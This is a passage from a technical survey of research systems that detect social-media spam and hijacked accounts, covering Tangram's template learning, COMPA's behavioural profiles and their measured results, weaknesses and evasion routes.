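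Tangram also uses the labels to target no-content spam. If more than 75% of a message is labeled as noise, Tangram flags it as spam without needing a template.

Now suppose that a cluster consists of three messages without any noise: "Ann wins URL", "Bob wins URL" and "Ann loses URL". (Real messages would have to be longer to share four words.) Tangram looks for a short sequence that contains the words of every message in the right order, possibly with other words in between. Computer scientists call this a common supersequence. Tangram builds it with a procedure called Majority-Merge, which takes the most common first word, removes it from the messages that begin with it, and repeats:

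| Step | First words | Word taken | What remains of the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, Bob, Ann | Ann | wins URL / Bob wins URL / loses URL |
| 2 | wins, Bob, loses | Bob (a tie) | wins URL / wins URL / loses URL |
| 3 | wins, wins, loses | wins | URL / URL / loses URL |
| 4 | URL, URL, loses | URL | nothing / nothing / loses URL |
| 5 | loses | loses | nothing / nothing / URL |
| 6 | URL | URL | nothing |

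The supersequence is "Ann Bob wins URL loses URL". Tangram makes a column for each of its words and a row for each message:

| Ann | Bob | wins | URL | loses | URL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | ε | wins | URL | ε | ε |
| ε | Bob | wins | URL | ε | ε |
| Ann | ε | ε | ε | loses | URL |

The table has two URL columns, and one is enough. Tangram can merge two columns with the same word if no row uses both and moving the word doesn't carry it past another word in its row. The left-hand URL can move right because the first two messages have nothing under "loses". Moving the right-hand URL left would change the word order of the third message. After the merge, the columns are Ann, Bob, wins, loses and URL.

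Next, Tangram joins columns whose contents correspond one to one. When the "Ann" column is filled, the "Bob" column is empty, and vice versa, so the two become one column. The same applies to "wins" and "loses". The names and the verbs stay separate because "Ann" occurs with both verbs. In a real campaign, this step also rejoins the words of a phrase, so "Lady" and "Gaga" end up in one cell if they always occur together.

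| Name | Verb | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | wins | URL |
| Bob | wins | URL |
| Ann | loses | URL |

Finally, Tangram lists the different values in each column and writes them as a regular expression, a pattern that a program can quickly compare with a text:

`^(Ann|Bob) (wins|loses) URL$`

The symbols at the ends require the whole message to match. The pattern matches four messages, including "Bob loses URL", which was not in the cluster. It does not match "Cal wins URL", because the name Cal does not appear in the messages Tangram learned from. With so few examples, Judo would have used a wildcard for the name. That would have caught "Cal wins URL", but also any real person who wins something and posts a link.

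Actual clusters can contain messages that don't belong, and each of these leaves its row mostly empty. Tangram keeps removing the row with the most empty cells until few enough empty cells remain. Neither this step nor Majority-Merge guarantees the shortest possible template. Gao and colleagues prove that finding the shortest one is NP-hard by showing that any method for doing so would also solve the shortest common supersequence problem, which was already known to be NP-hard. An exact search is therefore impractical on large batches.

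### Results for each kind of spam

Gao and colleagues fed the 2011 tweets to Tangram in the order in which people had posted them. They counted a spam tweet as caught by Tangram only if it matched a template or consisted mostly of noise. If only the auxiliary filter caught it, that counted as a miss for Tangram. The table shows the true positive rates, with the false positive rates in the last row:

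| | Share of spam | Tangram | Auxiliary filter | Both | Judo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template-based | 63.0% | 95.7% | 70.1% | 98.4% | 32.3% |
| Paraphrase | 14.7% | 51.0% | 51.4% | 70.1% | 52.2% |
| No-content | 8.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% | 83.1% | 41.9% |
| Other | 13.9% | 18.4% | 43.2% | 44.7% | 30.4% |
| All spam | 100% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 85.4% | 35.9% |
| Legitimate tweets flagged | | 0.12% | 0.27% | 0.33% | 5.0% |

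Tangram is far better than the others on template-based spam. Judo does slightly better than Tangram on paraphrases and much better on "other" spam. But it flags legitimate tweets about 40 times as often, so its loose patterns probably catch some of that spam by accident.

Since 3.3% of the tweets were spam, these rates give Tangram a precision of about 96% and Judo about 20%. Adding the auxiliary filter to Tangram catches more spam but lowers precision to about 90%. A platform that deletes messages automatically might prefer Tangram alone.

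The overall figure of 76.2% depends heavily on the mix of spam. Weighting Tangram's four rates by the shares of the categories gives

0.630 × 95.7% + 0.147 × 51.0% + 0.084 × 73.8% + 0.139 × 18.4% = 76.5%,

which is close to the reported result. With the January 2012 shares it would be 75.6%. Template-based spam had become more common by then, but so had "other" spam, on which Tangram does worst. If every template-based campaign had switched to paraphrases, and Tangram caught those at the same rate as before, the total would have been only 48%.

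Tangram is fast enough for a platform to check messages as people post them. An eight-core server took a median of 8 milliseconds to compare a message with more than a thousand templates, and never as long as 80 milliseconds. Building templates took 2.3 seconds on average, and the server could keep checking messages in the meantime.

Tangram needs only a few examples of a new campaign to build a template. Gao and colleagues took the five largest campaigns, built a template from a small random sample of each, and tested it on the rest. Templates built from 0.15% of the messages matched almost 100% of the remaining ones in all five campaigns. In a campaign of 60,000 tweets, that sample would be 90 messages. With 0.05%, the templates for three of the campaigns matched fewer messages because the samples were missing some phrases.

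That experiment leaves out the time needed to collect the examples. The dataset contains about 11,000 spam tweets a day. Once Tangram had most of the common templates, about 9% of this spam would get past them and reach the buffer through the auxiliary filter. With the filter's false alarms included, the buffer would fill in about 14 hours. A platform with access to every tweet would fill it sooner and could also use a smaller buffer.

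### Errors inherited from the auxiliary filter

Tangram wrongly flagged 15,271 tweets, and Gao and colleagues attribute 42.0% of these to templates that were too general. Empty options can make a template too general. The template for the "I wager" tweets also fits "My my, you this", which no operator is likely to have intended, and each added option multiplies the number of such combinations. Most are harmless gibberish, but a template with short, ordinary phrases can match something that people really write.

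Another 21.7% of the false positives were popular messages such as birthday wishes for Nelson Mandela, whose birthday fell within the collection period. The auxiliary filter had wrongly labeled some of these as spam, so Tangram built templates to match them and flagged other people's birthday wishes too.

The reported rates suggest that a lot of legitimate text gets into the buffer. Out of 100,000 tweets, about 3,300 would be spam. The auxiliary filter would catch about 300 of these that Tangram had missed, but it would also flag about 200 legitimate tweets that Tangram had let through. By this estimate, two in five messages in the buffer are not spam, though some of them may be spam from accounts that Twitter never suspended. Tangram can discard many of the legitimate messages because they don't form a cluster, but a greeting that thousands of people post in slightly different words does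 form one.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by attaching spam links to popular legitimate text, so that Tangram learns a template that blocks everyone who posts that text. Gao and colleagues reply that Tangram did not generate templates for legitimate-looking spam in their experiments, but the Mandela tweets show that it can generate them from legitimate text. They also argue that a platform would notice many copies with the links replaced. It might, but the template reduces every link to "URL" and so can't distinguish the copies from the original. A better safeguard, which they also propose, is to test each new template on legitimate messages and use it only if it rarely matches them.

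An operator can also try to evade the auxiliary filter so that Tangram never gets examples. Gao, Chen and colleagues simulated slower sending by randomly removing up to 80% of the spam from their data. This made little difference on Twitter, but on Facebook, removing 80% lowered the filter's true positive rate from about 81% to 49%. Their filter also automatically passes very short messages without links, and it can't read text inside images. Running several different detectors as auxiliary filters would make these weaknesses harder to exploit, but each would add its own false alarms to the buffer.

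### Spam from accounts that Twitter never suspended

All the error rates use Twitter's suspensions as ground truth, and the choice of labels affects them. The 2012 paper describes a collection of 17 million tweets, gathered from the same dates and in the same way. The researchers labelled a tweet as spam if the link-shortening service had disabled its link for breaking the rules. This gave 467,390 spam tweets, of which their filter caught 69.8%. When suspensions were used instead to label 558,706 tweets as spam, the same filter with the same settings caught 63.3%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the additional spam, which the filter was worse at detecting.

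Suspensions miss spam too. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2018), a study of spammers who ask people to call a phone number, found that 68.7% of the accounts were never suspended. The suspended accounts had been active for 33 days on average, compared with about three days for spammers who post links. Gao and colleagues waited at least seven months before checking for suspensions, so slow suspensions wouldn't have affected their labels much, but accounts that Twitter never caught would have. According to Lantern's summary of a 2013 paper by Verkamp and Gupta, Twitter's automatic filters caught only about half of the political spam around a Russian parliamentary election.

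Missing labels could bias the results in both directions. As with WarningBird, some apparent false positives may be spam from accounts that Twitter overlooked. Gao and colleagues corrected for this by removing the noise from each flagged tweet and treating the tweet as spam if the remaining text was identical to known spam. This is reasonable for most spam, but if Tangram flagged a genuine user who had copied a spammer's joke, that tweet would also be counted as spam.

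If neither Twitter nor Tangram detects a campaign, it isn't counted as a miss, which makes the measured true positive rate too high. The estimate that 63% of spam came from templates may also be too high. Repetitive posts are probably easier for Twitter to notice, so template-based spam may have been less common among the accounts it never suspended.

### Spam that no template fits

About 80% of the spam that Tangram missed was either paraphrase or "other" spam. Tangram relies on the parts of a message coming in a fixed order, so it has trouble with messages that express the same idea in different orders. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing the words in messages regardless of order. That could group more paraphrases, but it would also group more ordinary conversation about the same celebrity.

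Pitsillidis and colleagues anticipated that spammers might shuffle their words, and admitted that this could easily defeat Judo. They expected the tactic to hurt spammers, because an advertisement has to be roughly grammatical to persuade anyone. Language models have since made it easy to reword text grammatically.

Spammers could also make their templates more complicated. IEEE Computer Society's *Spammers Are Becoming “Smarter” on Twitter* (2016) lists templates based on finite-state machines among spammers' newer methods. A finite-state machine is a set of states with rules about which state can follow which. A spam generator built this way might open with a question or an exclamation and continue with phrases that suit that opening. Tangram could learn each route through the machine as a separate template if it had enough examples. If it merged several routes into one template, that template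 would also match combinations the spammer's software would never produce, which could cause more false positives.

Pitsillidis and colleagues thought that giving each bot its own template might be an easier way to evade detection, since readers would hardly notice the difference. Judo would then learn one bot's template and miss spam from the others. Tangram pools messages from many accounts, so it could still find phrases that the templates shared. But if each account used different phrases and posted only a few times, there might be no cluster to learn from.

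## COMPA: flagging posts that break an account's habits

A hijacked account usually has a long history of ordinary posts, so the attacker's first message may look out of place even if it doesn't match a known template and its link isn't on a blacklist. COMPA, which Egele and colleagues ran on tweets from 2011, looks for this contrast by scoring each new message against the account's behavioral profile. It then looks for groups of similar messages that are out of character for many of their senders.

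### Seven habits

COMPA builds an account's behavioral profile from the messages it has already sent. On Twitter these are the public tweets, and on Facebook they are the owner's posts on their own wall and on friends' walls. It needs at least ten messages, because a shorter history rarely shows the different ways in which a person uses an account. COMPA looks at seven features:

| Feature | What COMPA records | Type |
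|---|---|---|
| Hour | Hour of the day | Mandatory |
| App | Program that sent the message, such as Twitter's website or an iPhone app | Mandatory |
| Language | Language of the text, as guessed by a program | Mandatory |
| Proximity | Whether the message goes to someone in the sender's own local network | Mandatory |
| Topic | Hashtags | Optional |
| Links | Domain of each link | Optional |
| Interaction | Users whom the message addresses | Optional |

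Every message has exactly one value for each mandatory feature. An optional feature can have several values or none. For example, a tweet may contain three links or no links. For each feature, the profile lists the values that have occurred and how many messages had each. For optional features, it also counts the messages that had no value.

If someone has always posted between nine and ten, a message at five past ten shouldn't count as strange. COMPA therefore replaces each hour's message count with the average count for that hour and the hours before and after it. For example, if an account has posted nine messages in the nine o'clock hour and none in the hours around it, the adjusted counts are three each for eight, nine and ten o'clock.

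### Scoring a new message

COMPA gives a new message an anomaly score between 0 and 1 for each feature. The rules for a mandatory feature are:

1. If the value has never occurred in the account's history, the score is 1.
2. If it has occurred at least as often as the average value, the score is 0.
3. Otherwise, the score is 1 minus the share of past messages with that value.

Egele and colleagues give the example of an account with 12 posts in English and 9 in German, an average of 10.5 per language. A new post in English scores 0 because 12 is above the average. A post in Russian, which the account has never used, scores 1. A post in German scores 1 − 9/21, which is about 0.57, though they give it as 0.58.

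The printed formula for the average doesn't match this example, because it divides the sum of the counts by the number of messages instead of the number of different values. Every message has one language, so the formula would always give 1 (here, 21/21), and any language the account had used even once would score 0. The example must therefore show the intended calculation.

The rules are crude for people with mixed habits. This account's owner writes 43% of their posts in German, yet the next German post scores more than half the maximum. A value that has occurred before scores either 0 or more than 0.5, because a value with a below-average count always makes up less than half of the messages. A post in another language can also change German's score. If the owner posts once in French, the average count per language falls to 22/3 = 7.3, and German now scores 0.

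For an optional feature, any value that has occurred before scores 0. A new value's score is the fraction of past messages that had no value for that feature. If 80 of an account's 100 messages had no link, a link to a new site scores 0.8. If all 100 had links, that link would score 0.

By these rules, a message without a link also scores 0, even if every earlier message had one. But Egele and colleagues report in their conference slides a link score of 0.26 for a hijacker's tweet that contained no link, so the program they ran may have differed slightly from the published rules.

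### How much each habit counts

COMPA multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum exceeds a cut-off, the message violates the account's profile. Egele and colleagues learned the weights by training a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. They used 5,142 legitimate and 94 malicious tweets, and a much smaller set of messages for Facebook:

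| Feature | Weight on Twitter | Share of Twitter total | Weight on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | 3.3 | 44% | 2.2 |
| Interaction | 1.4 | 19% | 0.13 |
| Link domain | 0.96 | 13% | 1.1 |
| Hour | 0.88 | 12% | 0.06 |
| Language | 0.58 | 8% | 0 |
| Topic | 0.39 | 5% | Not used |
| Proximity | Not used | – | 0.08 |

The words of a message therefore have very little effect on COMPA's result. Language and topic together make up 13% of the total weight on Twitter, and COMPA identifies the topic only from hashtags. Changing the phrasing, spelling or subject has no effect if the language and hashtags stay the same.

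Suppose that a woman always tweets in English from the same iPhone app, and that 50% of her tweets have no link, 60% address nobody and 90% have no hashtag. A hijacker uses a new app to send an English tweet at her usual hour, with a link to a new site. The tweet scores 3.3 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 3.78. Now suppose that she herself tweets in Russian at four in the morning from her usual app, addressing a stranger, with a new hashtag and a link to a new site. That scores only

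0.88 + 0.58 + 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.39 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 3.13.

Egele and colleagues don't state the cut-off, but any cut-off that her own tweet exceeded would also catch the hijacker's.

The app's large weight makes sense because an attacker doesn't need a password if the victim can be persuaded to authorise an app that posts on their behalf. Thomas and colleagues found that 70% of the spam from accounts hijacked in 2013 came through apps, more than 9,900 of them. The platform adds the app's name to each message, so the attacker can't simply write in a different one.

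But how Egele and colleagues labelled their training data may also have raised the weight. They counted an account as compromised if a link led to a phishing page, if the topic switched abruptly from personal news to offers such as free gadgets, or if the web page of the app that sent the message was malicious. For Facebook, they also counted accounts whose posts came from an app that Facebook had since blocked. These criteria made hijackings through apps easier to recognise and so to include in the training data.

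They also checked whether the weights depended on the particular tweets in the training set by retraining the classifier on random subsets. The weights varied less as the subsets grew from 25% to 99% of the data. This is weak evidence of stability, because any two subsets that each contain 99% of the data are nearly identical, and all the subsets draw their malicious tweets from the same 94.

COMPA may be much less effective without data on the app. Seyler, Li and Zhai (2018), in *Identifying Compromised Accounts on Social Media Using Statistical Text Analysis*, rebuilt it from the features available in their data, which did not include the app. Their version classified 62% of accounts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was not entirely fair to COMPA, because they simulated hijackings by inserting tweets from another random user, and these tweets do not form a spam campaign.

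The app is also harder for outsiders to see now, though the platform itself still has this information. Newsweek reported in December 2022 that Twitter had stopped showing which device or app a tweet came from, but one user pointed out that the site's data interface still included it.

### Why one odd message is not enough

Genuine owners also break their habits. Egele and colleagues sampled one random tweet a minute for 44 days, 64,368 in all, and found that 4% violated their senders' profiles. Twitter's users posted about 150 million public tweets a day at the time, so flagging every violation would have raised roughly six million alarms a day, nearly all of them false.

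COMPA therefore ignores a single violation and looks for similar messages from other accounts within the same hour. It treats two messages as similar if they contain the same link or share four consecutive words, the test Tangram also uses to form its clusters. When comparing links, it drops everything after a question mark, where spammers often put an identifier that makes each link unique. It ignores links to YouTube and Facebook, because on those sites this part of the address identifies the video or page. It doesn't expand shortened links, because there were several million a day and the shortening services limited how many it could look up.

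Next, COMPA calculates what share of the messages in a group violate their senders' profiles. For a group of *n* messages, it raises an alarm if that share exceeds

max(0.1, 0.82 − 0.005*n*).

In a group of 10 messages, the threshold is 77%, so at least 8 must violate their accounts' profiles. In a group of 100, it is 32%, so 33 are enough. For groups of 144 or more, the threshold stays at 10%. Egele and colleagues chose a stricter threshold for small groups because a few people can easily use the same four words by coincidence, whereas a large group of similar messages is already unusual.

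Oddly, the formula can require fewer violations in a larger group. A group of 82 messages needs 34 violations to be flagged, but a group of 144 needs only 15. If 30 messages in the smaller group violate their profiles, COMPA doesn't flag the group, but it would if 62 more people posted similar messages without breaking their habits.

If 4% of messages broke their accounts' habits and these violations were independent, the chance of at least 8 in a group of 10 would be less than one in a billion. But violations are often not independent, because a popular new app can lead thousands of people to break their habits in the same way on the same day.

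When COMPA flags a group, it treats every sender in it as compromised, including those whose messages fit their profiles. A group of 100 could include 67 such senders. This helps find victims who happen to use the same app as the attacker, but it also flags anyone who copied the spam to warn their friends.

### Apps that post for their users

Apps such as Nike+ and Foursquare post templated messages for their users. A user's first such message comes from an app that is new to the account, often links to a site the account hasn't linked to before, and resembles posts from many other people. Hijacking campaigns show much the same pattern, so COMPA can mistake these messages for one.

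COMPA tries to exclude these apps in two steps. First, it takes a random sample of each app's messages and calculates the Levenshtein ratio for every pair. This ratio measures how similar two texts are, based on how many characters must change to turn one into the other, and ranges from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. If the average ratio is above 0.35, COMPA classes the app as a bulk application. Apps in which people write their own messages usually score lower.

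The second step separates popular bulk applications from spam. COMPA waits for the first message from the app that violates a user's profile, and then computes

popularity = accounts that had used the app before then × seconds since the app's first observed message.

If the result is above one million, COMPA treats the app as harmless and ignores its groups. An app with 1,000 users passes after about 17 minutes without a violation, and one with 100 users after just under three hours. An established app can go that long without a violation because its regular users already have it in their profiles. A spam app spreads through people who have never used it, so it is likely to cause a violation almost immediately.

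Egele and colleagues checked by hand and found that spam apps had very low popularity scores. But an attacker who knew the rule could probably raise an app's score in advance by opening 100 accounts and having them post through it for three hours. Accounts with fewer than ten messages have no profile to violate, and using the app is normal for accounts that have never used another.

Even without such tricks, template-posting apps caused a disproportionate share of the errors. When COMPA grouped tweets by text, 8.9% of the groups it flagged from these apps were false alarms, compared with 3.0% of those from ordinary apps. When it grouped them by link, the figures were 14.7% and 3.5%.

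### Results on Twitter and Facebook

Egele and colleagues collected about 10% of all public tweets between 13 May and 12 August 2011, more than 1.4 billion. Twitter allowed them only 20,000 requests an hour for older tweets, too few to build a profile for every sender, so each hour they grouped the new tweets and checked the groups from largest to smallest until they ran out of requests. Over the three months, COMPA built 7.25 million profiles and found 966,306 messages that violated them. That is about 13 violations per 100 profiles, compared with 4 per 100 for random tweets, so the groups contained more unusual behavior than Twitter as a whole.

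The Facebook data consisted of 106 million wall posts from five local networks, including London and New York, between September 2007 and July 2009. Because the data covered almost two years, Egele and colleagues looked for similar messages within eight hours rather than one hour.

| | Twitter, grouped by text | Twitter, grouped by link | Facebook, grouped by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 374,920 | 14,548 | 48,586 |
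| Groups flagged | 9,362 | 1,236 | 671 |
| Accounts flagged | 343,229 | 54,907 | 11,499 |
| Accounts wrongly flagged | 12,382 (3.6%) | 2,141 (3.9%) | 412 (3.6%) |
| Remaining accounts | 330,847 | 52,766 | 11,087 |

The paper's headline figure of 383,613 compromised Twitter accounts is the sum of the counts from two ways of grouping messages, 330,847 and 52,766. It may count some accounts twice, because the two methods often found the same campaigns, and more than 8,200 groups overlapped by at least eight messages. The number of different accounts could therefore be closer to 331,000.

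The error percentages are shares of the flagged accounts, so they correspond to a precision of about 96% and are not false positive rates.

To find the errors in the groups based on text, Egele and colleagues merged 7,899 of the 9,362 flagged groups into 496 longer campaigns and inspected some of the accounts in each. They checked the other 1,463 groups individually. If they could not confirm that a group was malicious, they counted all its accounts as errors, and they did the same for messages in non-Latin scripts, which probably made some of COMPA's correct decisions look wrong. If they confirmed a group, they counted every account in it as compromised, so someone who had merely copied the spam would not appear among the errors.

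A confirmed campaign may also include fake accounts, which COMPA is not supposed to report. Egele and colleagues ran a separate fake-account detector on 94,272 of the flagged accounts. It picked out 152, and a manual check showed that 52 were fake. The other 100 were hijacked accounts whose owners had rarely posted. The second detector could have missed some fake accounts, so 52 is a minimum, but the result suggests that spammers opened few of the accounts COMPA flags.

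A few popular Facebook apps caused so many false alarms that Egele and colleagues removed the six most popular from the data, including the game *Mafia Wars*. They argue that an administrator could easily exempt about three apps a year by hand. That seems reasonable, but the 3.6% error figure applies only after someone has exempted the worst apps.

Most of the Twitter accounts that COMPA flagged were being used by scams that promised more followers. Victims gave a website their password and authorised its app, which immediately posted an advertisement for itself from their account. The scammers then used other accounts they controlled to follow each new victim, who did gain followers as a result. As with the twitbr app that Chen and Subramanian tested, the owners had authorised an app but probably hadn't agreed to send spam. Only 0.3% of the groups contained no links, so COMPA's ability to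 work without them made little difference to the totals.

### What happened to the flagged messages

Three months after the experiment (one month, according to the slides), Egele and colleagues checked which messages were still online. Only 24% of messages from flagged accounts remained, compared with 82% of messages in groups that COMPA had classified as harmless and 84% of random tweets.

Of the accounts that had sent the flagged messages, 96.2% were still accessible and Twitter had suspended only 0.6%. Twitter would probably have suspended many more if the accounts had been fake. Most likely, the owners or Twitter removed the spam and kept the accounts.

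Thomas and colleagues later used the same pattern to distinguish hijacked accounts from fraudulent ones. They measured how many tweets in a cluster had disappeared and how many of its accounts Twitter had suspended, along with features such as the number of languages. Their classifier agreed with 99.4% of their manual labels. This supports the interpretation of COMPA's results, although a deleted tweet doesn't prove a hijacking. Someone who joined a follower scheme and then regretted the advertisement would delete it too.

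Some spam disappeared before COMPA could examine it. The system tried to compare the grouped messages with their senders' profiles within an hour of posting, but 400,389 of the messages were already gone. These may have included some of the most obvious hijackings. A platform could avoid this problem by checking messages before publishing them.

### Hijackings that COMPA missed

Counting the hijacked accounts that COMPA missed is much harder, because nobody had a complete list of hijacked accounts. Egele and colleagues first returned to the 64,368 random tweets, of which 2,606 violated their senders' profiles. Known, popular bulk applications had sent 415 of these. The researchers read the other 2,191 and found nothing malicious.

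This suggests that COMPA loses little by ignoring isolated violations. The analysis does not cover hijackers whose messages fit the victim's profile, because Egele and colleagues read only tweets that violated a profile. In their 2015 follow-up, they cite this analysis as showing "roughly 4% false negatives". That seems to be a mistake, since 4% is the share of random tweets that violated a profile.

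Their second test used the 79 tweets with blacklisted links, which they had found by looking up one day's links on five blacklists:

| What they found | Tweets |
|---|---|
| The tweet violated its sender's profile | 33 |
| The tweet fitted the profile, but its link resembled those in the 33 | 7 |
| The sender was a fake account | 20 |
| The link led to a popular news site or blog | 18 |
| The link led to a phishing page, and the tweet fitted the profile | 1 |

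They exclude the 20 fake accounts because COMPA looks only for hijacked ones. They also think the 18 links to news sites and blogs were harmless when posted, and that the sites were either hacked later or listed by mistake. That leaves 41 tweets from hijacked accounts. They count 40 of these as detectable and one as a miss, which would be a true positive rate of 98%.

COMPA had not actually flagged any of the 40, because their groups were too small for it to reach before it ran out of requests to Twitter. The 98% is an estimate of what it would have caught without that limit, and it holds only if the seven tweets that fitted their accounts' profiles would have ended up in groups with enough violations. The test also covers only hijackers whose links were already on a blacklist. Since blacklists miss most spam, the 41 tweets may not be typical.

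### How hard it is to imitate an owner

Egele and colleagues argue that a large campaign can't easily match the habits of all its victims. To match the app a victim usually posts from, an attacker might have to log in to each account from a real iPhone. To match the links, they would have to put their page on a site the victim had linked to before. They could copy the remaining habits only by downloading every victim's history and writing messages that fit it. They would also have to wait until each victim's usual posting hour, which would give the platform more time to respond.

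The argument about apps is strongest for victims who always use a particular phone app. An attacker who has the password can post through Twitter's website, which looks normal if the victim often posts there too. Thomas and colleagues found that 30% of the spam from hijacked accounts came through Twitter's web and mobile sites.

The argument about links has a larger gap, because COMPA records only a link's domain and does not expand short links. Once an account's owner has posted one bit.ly link, every later bit.ly link scores 0, wherever it leads. Most links on Twitter at the time were shortened, so an attacker could often match the owner's habit by using a popular shortening service.

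Attackers may also be able to collect the histories more easily than Egele and colleagues suggest, because the apps in the follower scams had permission to read their victims' accounts as well as post from them. Egele and colleagues had been slowed in their own work by platforms' limits on how quickly anyone can download other people's posts. Language models have also made it much easier than it was in 2013 to write a suitable message for each victim.

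Egele and colleagues simulated a worm to see how COMPA handles an attack that follows the account owner's habits. They modelled it on code that spread through Twitter's website in 2010 by posting itself from the account of anyone who moved the mouse over an infected tweet. They took real tweets that people had posted from the website and replaced the text with the worm, so each post kept the hour and app of the owner's original tweet. COMPA detected the outbreak after 20 minutes, when it had reached 2,256 accounts.

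In such a large group, violations by 10% of the accounts are enough, so an attack on thousands of people can be detectable even if it fits most of their profiles. The experiment therefore doesn't show that COMPA would recognise most of the messages individually. The worm also always posted the same text, which made its messages easy to group. An attacker could avoid this by giving every victim a different wording and link. Egele and colleagues suggest comparing the linked pages or using more flexible measures of similarity, but these would take more computing time.

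In 2015, Egele and colleagues added that a platform could check the sender's IP address and browser. These would probably be harder to imitate than any of the seven original features, because the attacker can't learn them from the victim's old posts.

### New accounts, small campaigns and lifelong bots

COMPA does not evaluate accounts with fewer than ten messages. Egele and colleagues consider these accounts a limited threat because they are new or inactive and so contribute little to large campaigns. Profiles of accounts just above the minimum are less reliable. False positives became less likely as the number of past tweets grew, since a longer history shows more of how the owner's posting normally varies.

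COMPA also misses small campaigns, because it needs about ten similar messages an hour to detect one. Egele and colleagues had access to only a tenth of all tweets, so a campaign would have had to send around 100 an hour for ten to appear in their data. A platform with access to all its messages could find smaller campaigns, but it would still need a different rule to detect an attack through a single prominent account.

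Egele and colleagues leave it to other detectors to find accounts that have been bots from the start. COMPA did flag 52 fake accounts, which violated their profiles mainly by posting at an hour when they had never been active before.

A recent method uses an account's history differently and can detect some of these bots. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, ask how much an account's behavior changes over time. They write each account's history as a string of symbols for actions, such as posting, replying or pausing, and another for content, such as text, links or images. They cut the action string into pieces of four symbols, with the matching content for each, and compare every piece with everything before it. If C(*x*) is the length of a string *x* after compression, the distance between an earlier string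 *s* and a new piece *t* is

(C(*st*) − min{C(*s*), C(*t*)}) / max{C(*s*), C(*t*)},

where *st* is the two strings joined together. If the new piece repeats an old pattern, compressing the two together takes hardly more space than compressing the longer one alone, and the distance is close to 0. A classifier then looks at how often an account has small, medium and large distances.

People usually changed moderately. Some collections of bots changed very little, as one would expect from a program that repeats itself. Others changed a lot, possibly because their operators had given them a new purpose or were trying to avoid detection. COMPA would have trouble with both types, because the first shows no change to detect and the second has no stable habits to break.

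Ariyarathne and colleagues tested the method on 32,056 bots and 42,773 human accounts from older Twitter collections. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86, compared with 0.92 for a version of Botometer that uses over a thousand features. That is a good result for only 20 features, but it may not carry over to other accounts. Nearly half of the human accounts came from a collection of celebrities, and nearly half of the bots came from another collection. Accounts from the same collections appeared in both the training and test data, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell those collections apart. The classifier would also miss a bot that changed its behavior about as much as a person does.

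## Hijacked accounts judged one at a time, by habits and by wording

COMPA normally acts on an unusual message only if other accounts are sending similar ones, so it can't detect an isolated attack like the false report on the Associated Press account. Without that condition, it would flag every message that breaks an account's habits, including the 4% of ordinary tweets that do so harmlessly. One remedy is to test only accounts with very regular habits. Another is to compare the wording of many messages from the same account, which doesn't require knowing which app sent them or at what hour.

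### Accounts with steady habits

Egele and colleagues tried the first remedy in 2015. They expected companies and news organisations to post more regularly than private users, because a well-managed business has a social media strategy. They chose 78 Twitter accounts belonging to popular websites, built a behavioral profile for each and scored its latest 100 messages as before. This time, a single message above the cut-off raised an alarm.

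| Messages out of 100 that violated the profile | Accounts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | Associated Press, Reuters, *The New York Times* |
| 1–4 | 27 | BBC News, Amazon, Google |
| 5–15 | 18 | CNN, Netflix, Wikipedia |
| 28–47 | 5 | WordPress, Booking.com, *The Guardian* |

Egele and colleagues conclude that high-profile accounts are considerably more consistent than average ones. This holds for the typical account on the list, which had two violations. But the five least consistent accounts produced nearly half of all violations, and they raise the overall rate to 5.4%, above the 4% for random tweets. A platform would therefore have to measure each account's regularity before relying on the test. *The Guardian* had the most violations, 47, possibly because several people ran the account with different apps and editing styles.

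A hundred messages are also too few to establish a very low rate, because an account with a true rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of showing no violations.

### Four real attacks and a staged one

The abstract of the 2015 paper mentions three attacks that COMPA would have caught, but the paper itself describes four:

| Account | Attacker's message | What broke the account's habits | What fitted |
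|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News Politics, July 2011 | Someone had assassinated President Obama | Sent from Twitter's website at night, with no link but with unusual hashtags and mentions | Language |
| Associated Press, April 2013 | An explosion at the White House had injured Obama | Sent from Twitter's website instead of the SocialFlow app, with no link | Hour, language |
| Skype, January 2014 | A warning against Microsoft's email products | Every other feature | Hour, language |
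| Yahoo News, August 2014 | An Ebola outbreak in Atlanta | Sent from Twitter's website instead of the TweetDeck app, with no link or mention | Not reported |

The test suits the four accounts well because they had only one violation between them in their latest 400 messages. COMPA can score a message before the platform publishes it, so it could also have helped before the tweets spread. More than 3,000 users shared the Associated Press tweet before it was removed, and more than 8,000 retweeted the one from Skype.

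Egele and colleagues used these same attacks to set the cut-off, so the result doesn't give a true positive rate. With this cut-off, their random tweets produced 2,606 violations, exactly the number they had counted for the original COMPA paper. This suggests that they chose the cut-off before the last three attacks happened, which would make the result less circular. Four attacks are still too few to show how often the test would miss one.

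COMPA probably flagged the Associated Press tweet mainly because of the app used to post it. The tweet's hour and language were normal, and under COMPA's published rules a missing link adds nothing to the score. An attacker who had broken into the organisation's SocialFlow account instead would probably have escaped detection.

A staged hack also shows how COMPA depends on an account's habits. On 21 July 2013, twelve strange messages appeared on the account of Chipotle, a US restaurant chain, which then said it was having trouble with the account. News sites reported a hack, but three days later Chipotle admitted that it had faked the incident for publicity. COMPA raised no alarm. The messages lacked the account's usual mentions of other users, but they matched its other habits, and Chipotle sent nearly all its tweets through one app, SocialEngage. COMPA also raised no alarm over a similar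 stunt by MTV.

COMPA classified the Chipotle messages correctly because it largely ignores message content. For the same reason, it would probably not have flagged the twelve messages if a disgruntled employee had posted them through SocialEngage.

### Measuring a change in wording

Seyler, Li and Zhai (2020), in *Semantic Text Analysis for Detection of Compromised Accounts on Social Networks*, take the opposite approach and use only the words, as they had in their 2018 paper. They assume that an attacker's choice of words differs measurably from the owner's. Since nobody knows in advance when an attack began or ended, their method tries many possibilities:

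1. Pick a random start and end in the account's history.
2. Count the words in the tweets between those points, and separately in all the other tweets.
3. Measure how much the two sets of word frequencies differ.
4. Repeat this 50 times, then give the minimum, maximum, mean and variance of the results to a support vector machine, which classifies the account.

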